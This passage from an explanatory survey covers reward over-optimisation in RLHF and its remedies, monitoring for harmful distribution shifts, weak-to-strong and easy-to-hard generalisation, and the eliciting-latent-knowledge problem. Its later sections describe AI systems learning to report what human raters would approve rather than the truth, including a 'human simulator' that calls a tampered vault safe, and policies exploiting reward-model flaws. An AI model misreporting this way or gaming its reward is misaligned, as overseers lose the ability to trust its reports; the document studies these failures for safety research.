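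The two reward models had similar scores on RewardBench, 92.0 and 95.2. RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so a reward model can score well on it and still fail on the answers that training produces. Wang and colleagues say that a low RewardBench score usually predicts poor results, but the highest-scoring reward model does not always produce the best policy.

### Four remedies

A KL penalty reduces the reward by b times the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. The best policy's probability for each answer is then the old probability times exp(reward/b), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The reward for an apology is 0.07 higher than for another answer, so with b = 0.05 the odds of an apology rise by a factor of e^1.4, or about 4, and apologies reach only 7.6% of answers. With b = 0.016 they reach about 60%.

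The penalty slows good changes as much as bad ones. A truly better kind of answer that began at 2% and scored 0.07 higher would also stop at 7.6%. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not give a better gold score for the same KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Nemotron-Cascade* extended stable training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model from 350 steps to 950 by combining a KL penalty, a different way of averaging the loss and a limit on extreme rewards, but it does not separate their effects. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of them, but each score took roughly ten times as much computation.

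Fresh human comparisons address the mismatch itself. A new random sample of 500 answers from the trained policy would contain about 300 apologies instead of ten, enough to estimate their approval rate to within about 5 percentage points rather than 28. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from recent versions of the model before the next round of tuning.

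Gao and colleagues calculated what such rounds might achieve. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d and the coefficients stay the same, the gold score rises by βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.4 to 3.2. These figures are calculated, not measured, and the formula can't hold for many rounds, since the gain would then grow without limit. New rounds also don't remove the loss from random noise, and each one takes raters' time.

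*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a cheaper substitute, in which the reward model receives the policy's internal states and adapts as they change during training. These states can indicate how the policy has changed, but they contain no new human judgements, so they can't establish whether people like the new answers.

**Reward-model ensembles** score each answer with several reward models and use, for example, the lowest score. If three models give an apology 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the policy's reward is 0.4. This works when the models give different scores to unfamiliar answers. If they all learned from the same comparisons that apologies are good, they will all score apologies too high. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues in 2023, says that ensembles "mitigate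 but do not eliminate" the problem. Running five reward models also takes about five times as much compute as running one of the same size.

**Distributionally robust training** prepares the reward model for a range of possible shifts. The developer minimises the worst average loss over all distributions whose mean squared weight is at most 1 + ρ, instead of the ordinary average loss. As long as no weight has to be negative, that worst case is

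mean loss + √(ρ × variance of the loss).

In the apology example, the ordinary mean squared error is 0.007. With ρ = 17.2, enough to cover the shift to 60%, the worst-case error is 0.216, so ignoring the apologies now adds much more to the training loss. But disputed comparisons also have high losses. If raters split 70 to 30 on a pair, the minority labels will always contradict the best prediction, and robust training gives them extra weight although there is nothing more to learn from them.

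The theoretical support is for a related idea, choosing the policy by a pessimistic estimate of its reward. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao in which a policy trained on the ordinary estimate can fail while one trained on the pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers. Neither approach can provide information about kinds of answers that nobody judged.

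### Fresh comparisons or fixed ones

Researchers disagree about how much a developer gains from using comparisons of the current policy's answers, known as on-policy preference data, instead of a fixed collection. The term "on-policy" causes some confusion because training can be on-policy even when the preference data is not. *Nemotron-Cascade* is strictly on-policy in that the current model writes every answer used in an update. But the human preferences behind its rewards were fixed, and the 82,000 comparisons included pairs written by other companies' models.

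That is the best evidence here for fixed data. The final 8- and 14-billion-parameter models trained for about 800 steps without a KL penalty. Their scores rose by 18 to 20 points on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests. A large reward model and familiar prompts seem to have been enough for this amount of training. The audit in *Causal Judge Evaluation* also supports fixed data, since a curve fitted to one policy's answers failed only for the adversarial policy. Fixed comparisons are also cheaper, and different teams can reuse them.

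Aouad and colleagues' results imply that a developer who keeps adding comparisons of the old policy's answers will gain less and less. Their upper limit assumes that whoever chose the pairs didn't know which answers were good. Comparing answers from an improved policy breaks that assumption, so the limit doesn't apply, and Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work. The bound of Tang and colleagues is also a reason to collect fresh comparisons, since C grows as the policy moves away from the old answers. Optimisation also pushes a policy towards answers the reward model overrates, so a heavily trained policy may resemble the adversarial policy more than the ones that passed the audit.

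None of these experiments compares two otherwise identical policies using equal numbers of human comparisons, one with comparisons of old answers and the other with comparisons of current ones, so they don't show how much fresh data helps. I think the case for fresh comparisons is strongest when the reward model is small, training is long or the policy's style has visibly changed. Otherwise, a developer can start with fixed data, as long as people keep judging a small random sample of current answers.

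### Raising an alarm from a few new labels

The developer can use those judgements to monitor the model for problems. But repeating an ordinary 5% test after every batch of labels will eventually give a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, avoids this with confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Its method tracks the model's average loss rather than its inputs, so it also ignores harmless shifts.

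Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, add predictions on unlabelled items to reduce the number of labels needed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound on the model's normal loss.
2. At each later step, take a few labelled and more unlabelled items from the current stream, and estimate the current loss with PPI, which corrects a judge model's predictions with labelled examples.
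3. Average these estimates over all steps so far, and compute a lower confidence bound on that running average.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the normal upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

The guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how bad the judge model is. A method that uses no new labels needs assumptions about the judge model's errors, and in one of the image tests such a method never raised an alarm.

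Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on a small language model that answered benchmark questions. Each step supplied one labelled and fifteen unlabelled items, and from step 200 onwards the questions included harder ones the model could not answer. The true running loss passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, or at step 530 when it used only the labels. It was faster with better judge models. A version that adjusts how much it relies on the predictions took 509 steps on average with the weakest judge model and 450 with GPT-4.1.

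The predictions therefore saved only about 30 labels out of 530 in the main comparison, and the alarm still came 220 steps late. The researchers also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay. The labels were benchmark answers, which are less noisy than people's opinions.

A developer could run the same monitor during RLHF, counting each answer that people reject as a loss of 1. In the apology example, the average loss would rise from 0.18 to 0.49. This works only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the current policy's answers. The monitor would detect a fall in average approval but not a rare, dangerous answer.

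The running average causes part of the delay, because it mixes recent failures with earlier successes. If the loss in the experiment jumped to a new level at step 200, the average took 80 bad steps to pass the limit. After 2,000 good steps, it would take 800. A developer who monitors a policy for a long time should therefore restart the average after each major update and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

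## When people can label only the easier cases

Every audit and monitor described so far needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. People could do this even for the hard questions in the running example, because the developer only wanted to know what people would approve. Sometimes the developer instead wants to know whether an answer is correct, and people can't reliably tell.

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 answers are long computer programs. Raters judge the other 90,000 answers correctly and approve 82% of them. They also approve 90% of the programs, which look tidy and run on a simple example. Only 60% of the 10,000 programs work, and the raters approve all of those. The true share of good answers is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.798, but the raters' labels on a random sample would give an estimate of about 0.828.

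If the raters decline to judge programs, overlap fails, so weighting cannot help and the share of good answers could be anywhere from 0.738 to 0.838. If the raters judge them anyway, the developer gets labels that measure approval instead of correctness.

An audit with those labels can be misleading. Suppose one judge model always predicts correctly whether a program works, and another always predicts correctly whether people approve it. On 200 random programs, the first model's average residual would be about 0.30, more than nine standard errors from zero, while the second's would be exactly zero. The developer would therefore discard the model that correctly predicts whether programs work and keep the one that predicts approval.

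### Two rules that fit the same labels

A cautious developer might label only the kinds of answer that people can judge, hoping that a model trained on them will also judge programs well. Two rules fit those labels perfectly: "the answer is correct" and "a person would approve the answer". They differ only on the 3,000 faulty programs that people would approve. This disagreement adds to the divergence term in the 2010 bound on the error in the pool.

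Bayes' rule shows why more labels of the same kind don't help:

P(correctness rule | labels) / P(approval rule | labels) = [P(correctness rule) / P(approval rule)] × [P(labels | correctness rule) / P(labels | approval rule)].

Both rules predict every label correctly, so the last factor is 1 whether there are 500 labels or 500,000. The outcome therefore depends entirely on the first factor on the right, which describes how strongly the learning method favoured each rule before training on any labels.

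Mistakes in the labels make things worse. Suppose the raters misjudge five of the 500 answers and the approval rule predicts those mistakes too. Under the correctness rule, they can only be random errors. Even with the best-fitting error rate of 1%, that rule gives the labels a probability of 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴⁹⁵, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³, so the evidence favours the approval rule by more than a trillion to one. Neural network training also rewards a model for predicting the raters' mistakes, though it isn't exact Bayesian inference.

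### Why unlabelled programs do not settle it

The developer has the programs themselves, but no reliable labels for them. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) work out when such unlabelled items can help. In their example, each item is a point on a plane. The learner knows that one of the two coordinates is enough to label every item in both sets, but doesn't know which one.

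A four-point example shows the difficulty. The labelled items are good at (1, 1) and bad at (−1, −1), and the unlabelled items lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The items at (1, −1) are good if judged by the first coordinate but bad if judged by the second. Both coordinates fit the labelled data perfectly, and in the unlabelled pool each takes only values the learner has already seen, so neither the labels nor the positions of the unlabelled items favour one coordinate over the other.

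Other arrangements are easier for the learner. If some of the labelled bad items lay at (1, −1), the labels alone would rule out the first coordinate. If the unlabelled items had first coordinates near 5, far from any labelled item, the learner could rule out that coordinate without labels for those items, provided it assumed that the right feature places every unlabelled item close to some labelled one.

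Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no learning method can rule out failure in the symmetric case. Whenever a wrong feature passes both tests, some labelling of the pool fits the labelled data and the assumptions but makes the method do worse than the best classifier by some fixed amount. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink to zero, however many labelled and unlabelled items the learner receives.

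A few correct labels from the pool are enough to break the tie. Their upper bound on the number needed grows with the complexity of the set of candidate features, but only logarithmically with the size of the labelled sample. In the running example, the two rules disagree on 30% of programs, so nine randomly chosen programs have a 96% chance of including at least one on which the rules disagree. A correct label for that program would decide between them. Ordinary raters can't supply that label, since by definition they would approve the faulty program.

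The developer can at least find out that the data don't settle the question. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) proposes searching for a simple "critic", a second classifier that agrees with the model on the labelled data but disagrees with it as often as possible on the pool. If no such critic disagrees with the model often, the model's error on the pool should be low, provided the true rule is simple in terms of the features the model has learned. If the search finds one that does, the error could be high. In the programs example, if the model used the correctness rule, a critic that used the approval rule would reveal the ambiguity, and vice versa, but the search would not show which rule was right.

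### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses the same problem for a powerful AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and choose actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But some complicated actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

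To predict the video accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on those and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

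Two reporters would do equally well in training because they give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. The **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into an answer. The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. After undetectable tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

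Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. They don't claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that it is plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

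### The first experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human with a small model. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new items, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

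Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. Across 22 language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. This share rose to nearly 80% when they added a loss term that encourages the student to make confident predictions even where these contradict the weak labels. The method worked particularly poorly for reward modelling, the task closest to judging assistant answers. They concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability, but that simple improvements could help a lot.

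Here the weak model labelled every kind of item, including ones it got wrong, and the labelled and test items had the same distribution. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, instead gave models correct labels on easy items only. They used seven measures of difficulty, including these:

| Data set | Easy training items | Hard test items |
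|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school | College |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" measures how much of the improvement from training on hard items a model also gets from training on easy ones. If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 58% after training on easy items and 60% after training on hard ones, easy training has recovered 80% of the improvement. The figure was between 70% and 100% in most of the paper's experiments. Easy data could even be better than hard data when the hard labels were more expensive or contained more mistakes. However, performance may begin to fall when the difference in difficulty between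 the training and test items is large enough.

The two measures can give different results. Suppose the strong model in the first example could already score 70% without any training. The student's 75% would still close half the gap on Burns and colleagues' measure, but training on the weak labels would have achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement from 70% to 90%. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained baseline because, in their experiments, the untrained strong model could do much better than a trained weak one.

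Clymer and colleagues built a test bed in 2023 to study how oversight generalises to areas where performance is hard to measure. Sun and colleagues (2024) rated difficulty by human standards and trained with reinforcement learning. According to Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, 2025), Sun and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on easy tasks did not necessarily do better on harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy tasks could judge harder ones. Training on easy tasks alone could even beat training on all tasks. If that holds widely, a developer should use human labels on easy tasks to train a reward model rather than to fine-tune a language model directly.

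### Larger gaps in difficulty

Kordi and colleagues tested the idea with a finer scale. They took the results of thousands of language models on six public benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty β and each model's ability θ from the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

They then sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

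Training on one difficulty group helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained on the easiest group improved on neighbouring groups but quickly got worse on the harder half. Across the benchmarks, models sometimes scored lower than before training when the difficulty gap between the training and test groups was large. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

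Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with difficulty for models on most benchmarks. A college question may be no harder for a language model than a high-school one, in which case good results on college questions show little generalization from easy to hard. But human measures of difficulty still matter to a developer who lacks labels for college questions.

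The baselines also differ. Kordi and colleagues report how much each model's score changed after they trained it, and they started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. On ARC, training on any group produced almost no gain. That could mean easy labels don't help with hard questions, or that the model had nothing left to learn from any labels. The result on MMLU-Pro is stronger evidence, since training on nearby groups did help there.

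Hard items may also differ from easy ones in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simpler instances of a task and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning helped. But the benefit was almost zero or negative when the researchers kept the procedure the same and changed how the task represented it. A rater's verdicts on short programs might therefore carry over better to longer programs than to a proof or a contract.

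Some evidence supports covering a wide range of difficulty where possible. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained student models under a teacher model's supervision, using only grade-school problems or only very hard mathematics. Either kind of problem could work, but these students generally did worse than those trained on a varied mixture. Because the supervision came from a model, this is only indirect evidence about which items people should label.

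### When the labeller is also on unfamiliar ground

A rater who can't check a program may also have little experience with programs. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, simulate this by training the weak model on one distribution and having it label items from another. The next table shows image-classification accuracy with AlexNet, a small, older network, as the supervisor and a much stronger network as the student.

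| Images | Change for the weak model | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | New hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | Different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student recovered about 61% of the gap without a shift but an average of 1.8% with one, although the gap was then much larger. In another test, Jeon and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to ImageNet pictures. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds.

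Shifts did less damage with text. In one experiment, the weak model learned from comparisons about helpfulness and then labelled comparisons about harmlessness. The student recovered 21.8% of the gap, compared with 23.3% when the weak model had learned about harmlessness from the start. The shifted runs had three times as much training data, so the shift probably did more damage than these figures show.

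Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several weak models to supervise the student. The student first trains on items where all the weak models agree. It then trains on all items while adjusting how much weight to give each weak model, and usually ends up giving most weight to the best one. With three weak models, the average share of the gap recovered on the shifted images rose from 1.8% to 16.1%.

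This works because the supervisors make different mistakes. If every rater approved the same 3,000 faulty programs, those programs would count as easy because everyone agreed on them, and the student would learn that mistake first. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that weak models that differ only in their random starting point may not represent the variety of human labellers. The concern here is that people may vary too little in what fools them.

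### Answers without any labels

If human labels on hard items are misleading, a developer can try doing without them, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On a gender-prediction task, human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, and the researchers report that prompting with such labels did not bring out all of the model's ability.

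The same researchers built a task to show where the method fails. They prompted the model to choose the better of two poems, but always counted the poem that mentioned the sun as correct. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate a poem's quality with mentioning the sun. The method can find only a concept that is already prominent in the model, which the researchers call "salient".

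In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods and methods trained on easy labelled items in cases where something else stands out more than the truth. They ran the tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, from 2024. The easy items were simple labelled statements comparing numbers, which they used to train a linear classifier on the model's internal activations.

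In one experiment, the methods had to choose the correct solution to an arithmetic problem from two options, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the two-rules problem, because "someone agrees with this solution" resembles "a person would approve it".

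In another case, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually accurate, but nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

They also tried to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or all of the training examples were safe, as they might be in practice. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, so random guessing would score 0.5. No label-free method scored above 0.75. Training a classifier on easy labels, in this case number comparisons, helped with the larger model, where it scored 0.87, but it scored only 0.67 with the smaller one.

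Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, which are not objectively right or wrong. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the arithmetic. Combining easy labels with label-free training, or combining many classifiers, helped in some tests but did not reliably solve any of the three problems. The team did not test full fine-tuning or the weak-to-strong methods, which might do better.

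### What the model already represents

Labels on easier cases may be enough if the model already knows what a correct answer is. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model already has good representations of the tasks that matter, so a weak supervisor only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows". They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data brings out knowledge and skills in a way that doesn't depend on difficulty. In terms of Bayes' rule, both claims give the correctness rule a much higher prior than competing rules.

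Sceptics argue that the experiments' design gave it this advantage. Canavan and colleagues point out that in most test data nothing stands out more than the truth, correct and incorrect items are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Researchers also need known answers to score a method, and Burns and colleagues say they checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A developer with 10,000 programs that nobody can check has no correct labels to test a method against. Canavan and colleagues warn that the method could then fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were catastrophic.

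Burns and colleagues raise two further doubts about their own set-up. First, a future model will probably represent human judgements very well, because it learns from human writing, whereas little in GPT-4's training would have led it to represent the mistakes of a small model. A model may therefore be more likely to learn to imitate its supervisor when the supervisor is human. Second, the training text contained many examples of people doing the test tasks well, which may have made those abilities unusually easy to bring out. Knowledge beyond what any person has written down could be harder to bring out.

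I find the optimistic case convincing for items that are slightly harder than the labelled ones, in the same format, and where people's mistakes are not systematic. It is much weaker for the faulty programs, which people approve because they look right. The agreeing character in Canavan and colleagues' experiment was a crude version of this problem, and even that misled most methods.

A developer can simulate the problem, but the choice of test labels matters. If they train on the easiest answers that raters can judge and test on the hardest, the correctness and approval rules agree on both sets, so a perfect score doesn't show which rule the model has learned. A better simulation uses labels from lay raters for training and from experts for testing, on items where lay raters are often wrong. Burns and colleagues mention an existing proposal of this kind, called sandwiching. The developer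 must still assume that a model which generalises beyond what lay raters can judge would generalise in the same way beyond what experts can judge.

### What each way out assumes

**Assisted human judgement** is meant to help people label harder cases. An AI assistant might explain a program part by part or point out a suspected fault for the rater to confirm. If this let people judge 8,000 of the 10,000 programs reliably, the part of the pool without usable labels would shrink from 10% to 2%, and the range for the overall share of good answers would narrow from 10 percentage points to 2. This assumes that people can judge a program by judging its parts, and that the assistant doesn't mislead them.

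Christiano and colleagues argue that the approach could fail even with honest assistants. Training might give a model knowledge that people would need far more computation to acquire, however well the assistants explained it. The reporter could then learn to simulate the best-informed human instead of an ordinary one, and would still miss any tampering that person couldn't understand.

A related option is to create difficult items whose answers someone knows. For example, a programmer could hide a fault in a working program. Christiano and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a human operator tampers with the vault and then labels the result. Such labels would rule out a model that only predicts what an ordinary rater would notice, but not one that recognises every fault a human could plan and misses other kinds.

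**Delayed outcomes**, such as a program crashing or a forecast turning out to be wrong, can provide labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. A developer who uses them has to assume that failures become visible and that the recorded cases resemble the rest. If 40% of programs are faulty but only half of those fail within a month, a developer who then counts every surviving program as correct would estimate that 80% work, when only 60% do.

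Waiting longer would help with faults that take time to show, but not with ones that never show. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber hides the theft of a diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips and reveals the theft. In another, the robber steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find a clue. The developer must also be able to tolerate the failures that happen before the labels arrive.

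Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another. For example, a model should not assign a high probability to both a statement and its negation. But a model can pass that test as easily by judging whether a person would believe a statement as by judging whether it is true. Consistency can identify the truth only if no other consistent rule is more salient to the model, and Canavan and colleagues' tests violated that condition.

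Stronger checks compare answers across situations. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other a thief has taken it. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, because its answer depends only on what people could observe. A direct translator can give different answers, so a developer might reward reporters whose answers respond to differences that people can't observe. The developer would have to assume that the reporter was responding to the diamond and not to some other difference in the predictor's internal state.

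Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising suspicious patterns across many answers, such as reporting tampering only in cases where people could have detected it. They object that a reporter could learn to make its answers look consistent as a set, just as it could learn to make each one look convincing. A later post, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, discusses how to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts only that the video will show it staying. People would not have to judge the hard cases, but they would need a reliable way to recognise the difference from the model's internals.
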